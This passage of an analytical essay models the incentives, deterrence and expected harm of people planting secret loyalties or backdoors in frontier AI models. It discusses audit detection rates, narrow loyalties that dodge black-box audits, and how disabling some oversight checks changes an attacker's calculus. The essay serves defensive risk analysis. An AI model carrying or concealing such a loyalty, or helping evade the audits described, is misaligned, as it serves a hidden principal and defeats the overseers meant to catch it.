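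He also doesn't have to take the whole risk when he plants the loyalty. He can give the model small jobs first, see how it behaves, and decide years later whether to trust it with an army. An ordinary failure before then might do him little harm, especially if the loyalty just wears off. The 90% risk could stop him from handing over power, but it is a much weaker reason not to plant the loyalty.

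## Whether the risk of being caught deters each actor

The risk of discovery might deter an executive from planting a secret loyalty even if the risk of failure does not. In the formula for the attacker's expected net gain, N, d is the probability of discovery and L is the resulting loss.

### How likely discovery has to be

An attempt is worth making as long as (1 − d) · s · V is larger than d · L + C. Solving for d gives the chance of discovery at which the attempt stops paying:

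d* = (sV − C) / (sV + L)

The numerator is the payoff the attacker would expect if discovery were impossible. The denominator is what the attacker would lose if discovered, which is that expected payoff plus the penalty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief could make $1 million, would lose $5 million if caught, has to spend $100,000 and expects the behavior to work half the time. Then sV is $500,000, and d* is $400,000 divided by $5.5 million, or about 7%. Suppose also that a leader values control of a country at $100 billion, would lose $1 billion if caught, has to spend $100 million and also expects the behavior to work half the time. Then sV is $50 billion, and d* is $49.9 billion divided by $51 billion, or about 98%.

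| Attacker | V | L | C | s | d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | $1 million | $5 million | $0.1 million | 50% | 7% |
| Leader | $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 50% | 98% |
| Leader facing a far heavier penalty | $100 billion | $50 billion | $0.1 billion | 50% | 50% |
| Leader with an unreliable behavior | $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% | 45% |

A modest chance of discovery deters the thief, but the leader goes ahead unless discovery is almost certain. Actors with the most to gain are the hardest to deter because they can't lose more than they have, while V may have no limit and can grow to include power over a whole country. The penalty would have to be about $636 billion to deter the leader at the thief's threshold of 7%.

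Making the behavior less reliable also deters the leader. In the table, cutting the chance of success from 50% to 1% has a slightly larger effect than multiplying the penalty by 50. As long as it is hard to give a model exactly the intended goal, that difficulty may therefore protect people from ambitious attackers better than the threat of prison does.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the chance of being caught before the behavior pays off, but the police can arrest a thief years later. If the thief in the table also faced a 10% chance of arrest afterwards, the expected punishment would be $500,000, which cancels the expected proceeds, so the scheme would not be worth trying even if nobody could detect it in time. A leader who has taken over a country appoints its prosecutors, so he has much less to fear from a late discovery.

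The formula also assumes that people don't mind risk. Suppose instead that the leader starts with $10 billion and each doubling of his fortune gives him the same extra satisfaction, a common way for economists to describe caution about money. This caution lowers his threshold only from 98% to 91% if discovery would cost him $1 billion, but from 85% to 33% if it would cost him $9 billion. Penalties that take nearly everything can deter a cautious leader quite well, although the people who try to take over countries may not be cautious.

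Guilt belongs in C, as a cost rather than a penalty, because a person who feels guilty suffers whether or not anyone finds out. If guilt would bother the thief as much as losing $400,000, the scheme isn't worth trying, whatever the chance of discovery. Many people would refuse however much they were offered, and this is probably the main reason most engineers with access to a model never think of tampering with it. Conscience is less likely to stop a leader who has persuaded himself that the country needs him.

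Losing allies may be the largest part of L for a politician or a chief executive, whose position depends on a board, a party or a circle of colleagues. The formula can include this loss only if someone assigns it a value, and that value could fall over time. If AI can replace soldiers, officials and engineers, as Davidson and his colleagues expect, a leader who loses human supporters loses less. AI progress would then make leaders less afraid of exposure while also making a loyal model more useful to them.

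### What each actor stands to lose

Employees and criminals mostly risk prosecution. Employees also risk their careers, and Davis Lu's four-year sentence shows that they can go to prison. Terrorist groups risk military retaliation, while an anonymous prankster risks very little and may enjoy the publicity.

A state risks sanctions and retaliation only if the victim can work out who was responsible. Suppose a planted behavior is worth $10 billion to a state, has a 20% chance of working and costs $300 million, and retaliation would cost another $6 billion. If every discovery led back to the state, the attempt would lose money on average once the chance of discovery passed 21%. If only one in four did, that threshold would rise to 49%. Banerjee and Aarne treat this risk of attribution as a real constraint on states.

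Governments also differ in how much they fear exposure. German intelligence left the Crypto AG operation because of that risk, while the CIA stayed. A government already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from new ones.

Leaders risk losing office, but they may be able to influence whether anyone investigates. Banerjee and Aarne note that a chief executive can pass off unusual access to a model as a business need and may influence the company's internal reviews. This lowers both d and L. An engineer who asked for the same access would have to explain it to a manager.

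A president risks impeachment, defeat at the next election or prosecution after leaving office, but may also have power over the investigators. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent. The request may be innocent, but an investigator who suspected that a model was loyal to a president would not want the findings to go through the president's staff.

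### Whether the law covers an authorized employee

An employee's legal risk depends partly on who they were working for. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. That law is mostly about stealing trade secrets, but it also covers altering them, and a company's model weights are very likely a trade secret.

In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. No court appears to have tested whether it applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

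Their doubt is reasonable. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer who is entitled to edit training data could make a similar argument.

But another part of the same law punishes people who send code or commands to a computer and intentionally damage it without authorization. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. Prosecutors used this part against Lu, even though he had legitimate access. This part seems to fit a planted behavior fairly well, since no developer would knowingly approve one. Proving damage may be harder, because Lu's code plainly stopped people from working, whereas a model that slightly favors one supplier still does its job.

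A chief executive has a better defense than an engineer, because he usually decides what the company authorizes. Prosecutors might have more success arguing that he defrauded customers, investors or the government. Volkswagen's guilty plea, for example, covered a conspiracy to defraud the United States.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron as warnings about powerful people who answer to nobody. The founder of Theranos and a former chief executive of Enron both went to prison, but juries convicted them only after their companies had collapsed, when they had little power left to protect themselves. An executive with a loyal model that worked would have much more.

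### A short list of suspects

Banerjee is fairly optimistic about deterrence because a planted loyalty, unlike accidental misalignment, is the work of someone who can fear punishment.

He also thinks investigators would know whom to suspect. His roughly 25 high-priority principals are the leaders of AI companies and senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and US-allied countries. Adding technical insiders expands the list to between 500 and 2,000 names, most of them low-priority. An auditor can test whether a model is loyal to each of these people, which is much easier than looking for any hidden goal it might have.

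A longer list produces more false alarms. If each test had a 1% chance of raising one, an audit of 25 names would have a 22% chance of producing at least one. An audit of 2,000 names would produce about 20, and someone would have to investigate them all. The list is also less useful against a thief, whose backdoor may not favor any recognizable person.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues found that models with simple backdoors often looked odd, but even when the researchers knew a backdoor's purpose, their best method identified its trigger only 42% of the time. That figure isn't an estimate of d, which also depends on whether anyone looks and how good the attacker is. But if d were close to 42%, it would easily deter the thief in the table and have almost no effect on the leader.

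Banerjee expects attackers to use a company's own AI research systems to plant a hidden loyalty. A person would then have to ask for it in fairly plain language, so the company could monitor what people ask its AI systems to do, which would be easier than checking everything those systems produce. The attacker will also usually want a way to confirm that the loyalty is there, and defenders might find the same evidence.

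One discovery can also end an attacker's career. A company that traced a hidden loyalty to an engineer could dismiss the engineer, and no other AI company would hire them. An engineer who faced a 20% chance of discovery on each attempt would have about an even chance of being caught by the third. Banerjee admits that the risk of being caught deters a state less, because a state can send another recruit or break in again. It also does little to deter a leader who thinks he needs to succeed only once.

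### Loyalties that nobody planted

A model could become loyal to a person by accident, so finding a loyalty might not incriminate anybody, as Banerjee's argument assumes it would. A model can usually identify the company that made it, and its training data includes many stories about loyal servants and machines devoted to their creators. xAI gave a similar innocent explanation when Grok searched for Elon Musk's opinions.

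How much the possibility of an accident protects a culprit depends on whom the loyalty benefits. Suppose that, out of every 100 models, ten become loyal to their company's chief executive by accident and one does so because he arranged it. An investigator who finds such a loyalty should put the chance that he planted it at only 9%. Now suppose that, out of every 10,000 models, one becomes loyal to an obscure engineer by accident and ten do so because the engineer tampered with them. An investigator who finds that loyalty should put the chance that the engineer planted it at 91%. These figures are invented, but the people with the most to gain from a loyal model tend to be the ones who can most plausibly blame an accident.

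A loyalty that seemed designed to escape notice would be much harder to explain as an accident. Someone who plants a behavior also has to change something, such as the training data or the weights, and a company with good records can look for the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly edit, approval by several people before a company releases a model, and a record of who approved it. Claiming that the loyalty was an accident would be risky at a company that did all this, but it might work at one with poor records.

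A leader could also discover that a model is accidentally loyal to him and say nothing. He could benefit much as he would from a planted loyalty, without spending anything to create it, and a prosecutor might struggle to name a crime he had committed. But his silence could ruin him if colleagues found out, so even a dishonest leader would have some reason to report the loyalty and have the company remove it.

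### Safeguards in December 2026

The newest safeguards in the United States are promises. On December 3, 2026, six companies that had signed an accord with the White House agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to do:

- By December 31, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
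- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Such controls might catch a coding agent that steals passwords for a thief, but a model can give a minister slanted advice without accessing anything unexpected.

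Since October 15, Anthropic has given outsiders more access by letting six people from METR use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, but its redactions limited what METR could publish in November.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had pledged in September that such evaluators would help assess the training process as well as finished models. This could help them catch an attacker, who has to interfere with that process somewhere. But SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Publication would still threaten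 an executive with something to hide, provided the evaluators found it before he ended their access.

METR had doubts about Anthropic's ability to detect risks before this arrangement began. On October 20 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

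The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' doubts were about misalignment in general, but they also matter for planted behaviors, because monitoring that might miss an accidental fault could also miss a deliberately concealed behavior.

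Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) gives less than a page to its argument that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, finds that argument unsatisfying.

It isn't clear that any of these safeguards would stop a chief executive. The company hires the outside auditor, and the internal safety team presumably answers to management. Only the board committee is meant to have authority over him, and whether it does depends on how independent its members are and whether they can see the training records. Requiring several people to approve a change would make it harder for him to act alone, but only if he couldn't waive the rule or choose all the approvers.

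Suppose a company had six independent checks, each catching half of all attempts. Together they would catch about 98%, just enough to deter the leader in the table. If he could switch off three of them, the other three would catch 88%, and he would go ahead.

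## Whether many small payoffs or a few large ones make up the risk

Very few leaders may ever try to plant a secret loyalty, but they could still account for most of the risk, because one success could do more harm than thousands of thefts. A simple sum allows a comparison. For each kind of actor,

expected yearly harm = number able to try × yearly chance that each tries × chance of success × harm per success

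The attacker's payoff doesn't appear in this sum. It matters only indirectly, because actors with more to gain are more likely to try.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups could tamper with a frontier model. Each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, and each success does $10 million of harm. On average, the groups make ten attempts a year and one succeeds, so the expected harm is $10 million a year.

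If we add 20 company and government leaders, each with only a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year and the same 10% chance of success, one of them succeeds on average once in 500 years. But a success does $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 billion a year.

Removing every criminal would cut the total harm by about 0.05%. For the two groups to do equal harm, each leader's yearly chance of trying would have to be 2,000 times smaller, or one in 2 million. Even if three of the four figures for the leaders were each ten times too high, the leaders' total would still be twice the criminals'.

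The other attackers fall in between. The figures in this table are invented, although the 2,000 employees match Banerjee's highest count of possible principals.

| Actor | Number | Yearly chance of trying | Chance of success | Harm per success | Successes per year | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| Ideological groups | 500 | 5% | 0.1% | $100 million | 0.025 | $2.5 million |
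| Rogue employees | 2,000 | 0.1% | 5% | $1 billion | 0.1 | $100 million |
| Rival states | 5 | 10% | 5% | $200 billion | 0.025 | $5 billion |
| Leaders | 20 | 0.1% | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.002 | $20 billion |

Criminals account for 87% of the successes but 0.04% of the harm. Each state is far more likely to try than any other actor except an ideological group, which matches Banerjee and Aarne's ranking, but leaders still account for four times as much expected harm as states. Someone who judged the risk from experience would probably overrate criminals and underrate leaders, because there is a 98% chance that no leader would succeed in ten years.

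The leaders' total may be too high because some of them would take power openly if they couldn't do it secretly, and preventing planted behaviors would not prevent that harm. If three in four would do so, stopping planted behaviors would save only $5 billion a year, which is still 500 times the criminals' total.

### Estimating something that has never happened

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for ordinary cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would add to each factor in one kind of ransomware attack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the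 other quantities have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results to make decisions, even though ransomware is a common crime with years of data available.

Averages can also mislead when the factors being multiplied are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, as Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Suppose the estimates of the leaders' chance of trying and the harm they would do are each equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. The middle estimate of their yearly harm is still $20 billion, but the average rises to about $274 billion. More than 80% of that average comes from the one case in nine where both estimates are ten times too low. Even in the mildest case, the harm is $200 million, or 20 times the criminals' total, so the leaders' ranking above the criminals is much more certain than the amount of harm.

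It holds only if the starting figures are roughly right, and there is no record of AI-enabled takeovers to check them against. In 2009 the Pentagon asked JASON, a panel of scientific advisers, how well the country could predict catastrophic terrorist attacks with little or no precedent. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that the panel replied that nobody can validate a model of events that have never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon."

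Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a similar objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI. They think such forecasts are speculation presented as measurement. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. But they accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful.

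This objection is strong against quoting the $20 billion as a finding but weaker against making rough comparisons, because a company with one security budget has to divide it somehow. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to rough, contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers supplement experts' probabilities with other tools for handling uncertainty. The break-even figure of one in 2 million is useful in a similar way, because a person can judge, without settling on an exact probability, whether leaders are really that unlikely to try.

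### How sure someone would have to be

There are good arguments that leaders are very unlikely to try planting hidden behaviors, though these arguments could be wrong. A rich and famous executive has a great deal to lose, and a president may be able to get an obedient army openly.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to take this into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

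P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

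*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an example of the same problem. A physicist said the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of an error in the reasoning must be far greater than that.

Suppose someone argues that leaders would never plant a secret loyalty. If each leader has the table's 0.1% yearly chance of planting one when that argument is wrong, leaders would do less expected harm than criminals only if the argument were more than 99.95% certain to be right. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Arguments about what powerful people will do in unprecedented circumstances are presumably less reliable than biomedical papers.

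This reasoning can't show that 0.1% is the right figure. Ord and colleagues point out that doubts about an argument reliably raise an estimate only when it starts out extremely low. They could just as well lower a moderate estimate.

Taken too far, the method would also let anyone win an argument by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward for it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply relies on the same forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, but it fits the example here, where the chance that at least one leader succeeds is about 0.2% a year, or 2% over ten years. Davidson's rough estimate for AI-enabled coups of all kinds is similar.

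At the break-even point, however, the chance of any leader succeeding would be one in a million a year. Someone could then reasonably choose to stop the thefts that happen every year and ignore the leaders, even though the two sums are equal.

### When small payoffs lower the total

Criminals' lack of interest does protect a company whose model can't do much harm. Suppose the model can do nothing except approve invoices of up to $50,000. Nobody could use it to take over a country, so thieves account for nearly all the risk. If a lower invoice limit deterred half of them, the total risk would fall by at least half.

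Small payoffs also reduce the risk if powerful people need help from those who have little to gain. A minister who wants a loyal model but knows no machine learning has to find someone who can build one. If only one leader in ten could find willing engineers, the expected harm from leaders would fall from $20 billion to $2 billion a year.

But a leader can overcome an engineer's lack of interest with money. Someone who expects to control a country can promise far more than any ransomware gang earns. The engineer's conscience and fear of prison are probably better protection.

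Leaders are also starting to need fewer engineers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organization now uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor. People remain in charge of both companies' research, but they don't always follow the details. Pistillo and colleagues quote one developer as admitting that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand."

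### When small payoffs don't help

Cheap attacks can add up if AI tools make many more people capable of them. For criminals to match the leaders' $20 billion, the tools would have to make 20 times as many groups capable, each group ten times as likely to try, and each successful attack ten times as harmful. That would mean 200 successful attacks a year, each doing $100 million of harm. Companies would surely respond to losses that large, so criminals probably couldn't keep it up for long, but they could do tens of billions of dollars of harm first.

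Criminals can also do far more harm than their earnings suggest. Spam did about $100 of harm for each dollar it brought in, and a planted behavior could do much more harm per dollar. A thief might use a flaw in a popular coding agent to steal $1 million, and leave thousands of companies to check and rewrite their software at a cost of $100 billion. If one criminal success in 100 ended that way, the expected harm from criminals would rise from $10 million to about $1 billion a year, with no increase in their earnings.

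Fewer people try for a small payoff, which makes such an accident rarer. But the small payoff doesn't limit the damage when someone does try, and a thief has no reason to consider other people's losses.

### What the lack of known cases can show

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a frontier model. Kwon and colleagues' examples are loyalties that researchers trained into openly available models, and the deployed model that consulted one person's views, which may have been an accident.

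How reassuring this is depends on how likely people would be to find a loyalty if one existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a released frontier model has one. If people would find it 90% of the time, finding none should lower that estimate to about 1%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 9.5%.

The true chance of being caught is unknown, but some evidence suggests it could be low. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who didn't know whom a small test model served could not reliably tell it from an ordinary model by its behavior. A real attacker could also be exposed by colleagues who talk or investigators who search the company's records, though both groups would need some reason to be suspicious.

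The lack of known thefts is more informative, because people tend to notice missing money. The table estimates that criminals succeed once a year on average. At that rate, if victims always noticed, three years without a known theft would happen only about 5% of the time. No such theft through a leading company's model has become public, so the table's rate for criminals is probably too high.

A takeover would also be hard to miss, but the fact that none has happened is almost no help in judging an estimate of 0.2% a year. At that rate, three years without a takeover would be 99.4% likely. Even at 50% a year, the chance of three such years would be one in eight. Patient attackers may also be waiting for models that can build their successors, so the recent past is a poor guide to what they will do.

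The absence of known cases therefore lowers the estimate for criminals much more than the estimate for leaders. This increases the imbalance between them, though it gives no new reason to think that any leader has tried.

Smaller, more frequent events might be a better guide. According to Aftergood, JASON suggested that analysts could assume rare events are linked to common ones they can model. For planted behaviors, the common events might include executives demanding exceptions to security rules, or unauthorized changes like the two that xAI reported within about three months in 2025. A rise in such events would be a warning. But the link is an assumption, and nobody yet knows how many ignored rules there are for every attempted takeover.

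### Where effort should go

Defending against the actor with the highest expected harm isn't always the best use of money, because some harm is much easier to prevent. Suppose a company can afford only one of three measures, each costing $50 million a year. The effects below are guesses, applied to the figures in the earlier table.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Expected harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
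| Screening public data | 90% less harm from criminals and ideological groups | $11 million |
| Guarding against insiders | 50% less harm from employees, 20% less from states | $1.05 billion |
| Limiting executives | 10% less harm from leaders | $2 billion |

Limiting executives ranks first even though it prevents only 10% of the harm expected from them. It would rank below guarding against insiders if it prevented less than about 5%, which is quite possible because executives run the company that has to enforce the limits. *AI-enabled coups* calls on AI projects to design and enforce rules against misuse, and enforcing them is likely to be harder than designing them.

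The best defense depends on what one believes about the attackers. If each leader has a one in 2 million chance of trying in a given year, limiting executives would prevent only $1 million of harm a year, and guarding against insiders would be the best of the three options. If cheap attacks spread until they do $20 billion of harm a year, protecting public data should come first, because a 90% reduction there would prevent $18 billion of harm a year.

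Screening public data may also be worth more than the table shows, because states can publish poisoned text too. If screening reduced the states' expected harm by 5%, it would save another $250 million a year and easily cover its cost.

Some evidence suggests that screening can work. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model look for planted examples in training data, and it found them even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. But 3% is nearly 20,000 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Lamerton and Roger's examples were also the kind used in post-training, so their result is more encouraging for a company that screens its private data for tampering by insiders.

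Some measures work against several attackers at once. A record of training data that nobody can secretly alter makes tampering harder for an engineer, a foreign spy, and a chief executive who can't order an exception. Anyone who doubts the figures in these tables has reason to favor such measures, because their value depends less on which attacker matters most.

Davidson gives these records a central place in his January 2026 note for Forethought. He divides research on preventing catastrophic data poisoning according to how good AI companies' security will be, rather than by attacker:

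- Plan A is for companies that stop anyone from swapping a released model for another, audit their models, and keep tamper-proof records of all training data. He would give it about 40% of additional research effort.
- Plan B is for companies that do the first two but don't keep the records. He would give it about 55%.
- Plan C is for companies that only audit their models. He would give it about 5%.

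Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will have helped them build the necessary systems. But the risk under Plan A is lower, so research on it can prevent less harm. Plan B is more dangerous, and companies are most likely to be relying on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Research on Plan B is therefore urgent, even though he expects it to prove inadequate eventually and wants companies to use it only until they reach Plan A.

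Davidson gives Plan C only 5% because machine-learning research can hardly help there. If someone can replace a released model, better ways of examining the original won't help, and the company needs better security. The most useful research might be a demonstration alarming enough to make companies improve. Davidson still thought Plan C carried the highest risk of the three, and he suspected that it described the frontier companies at the time.
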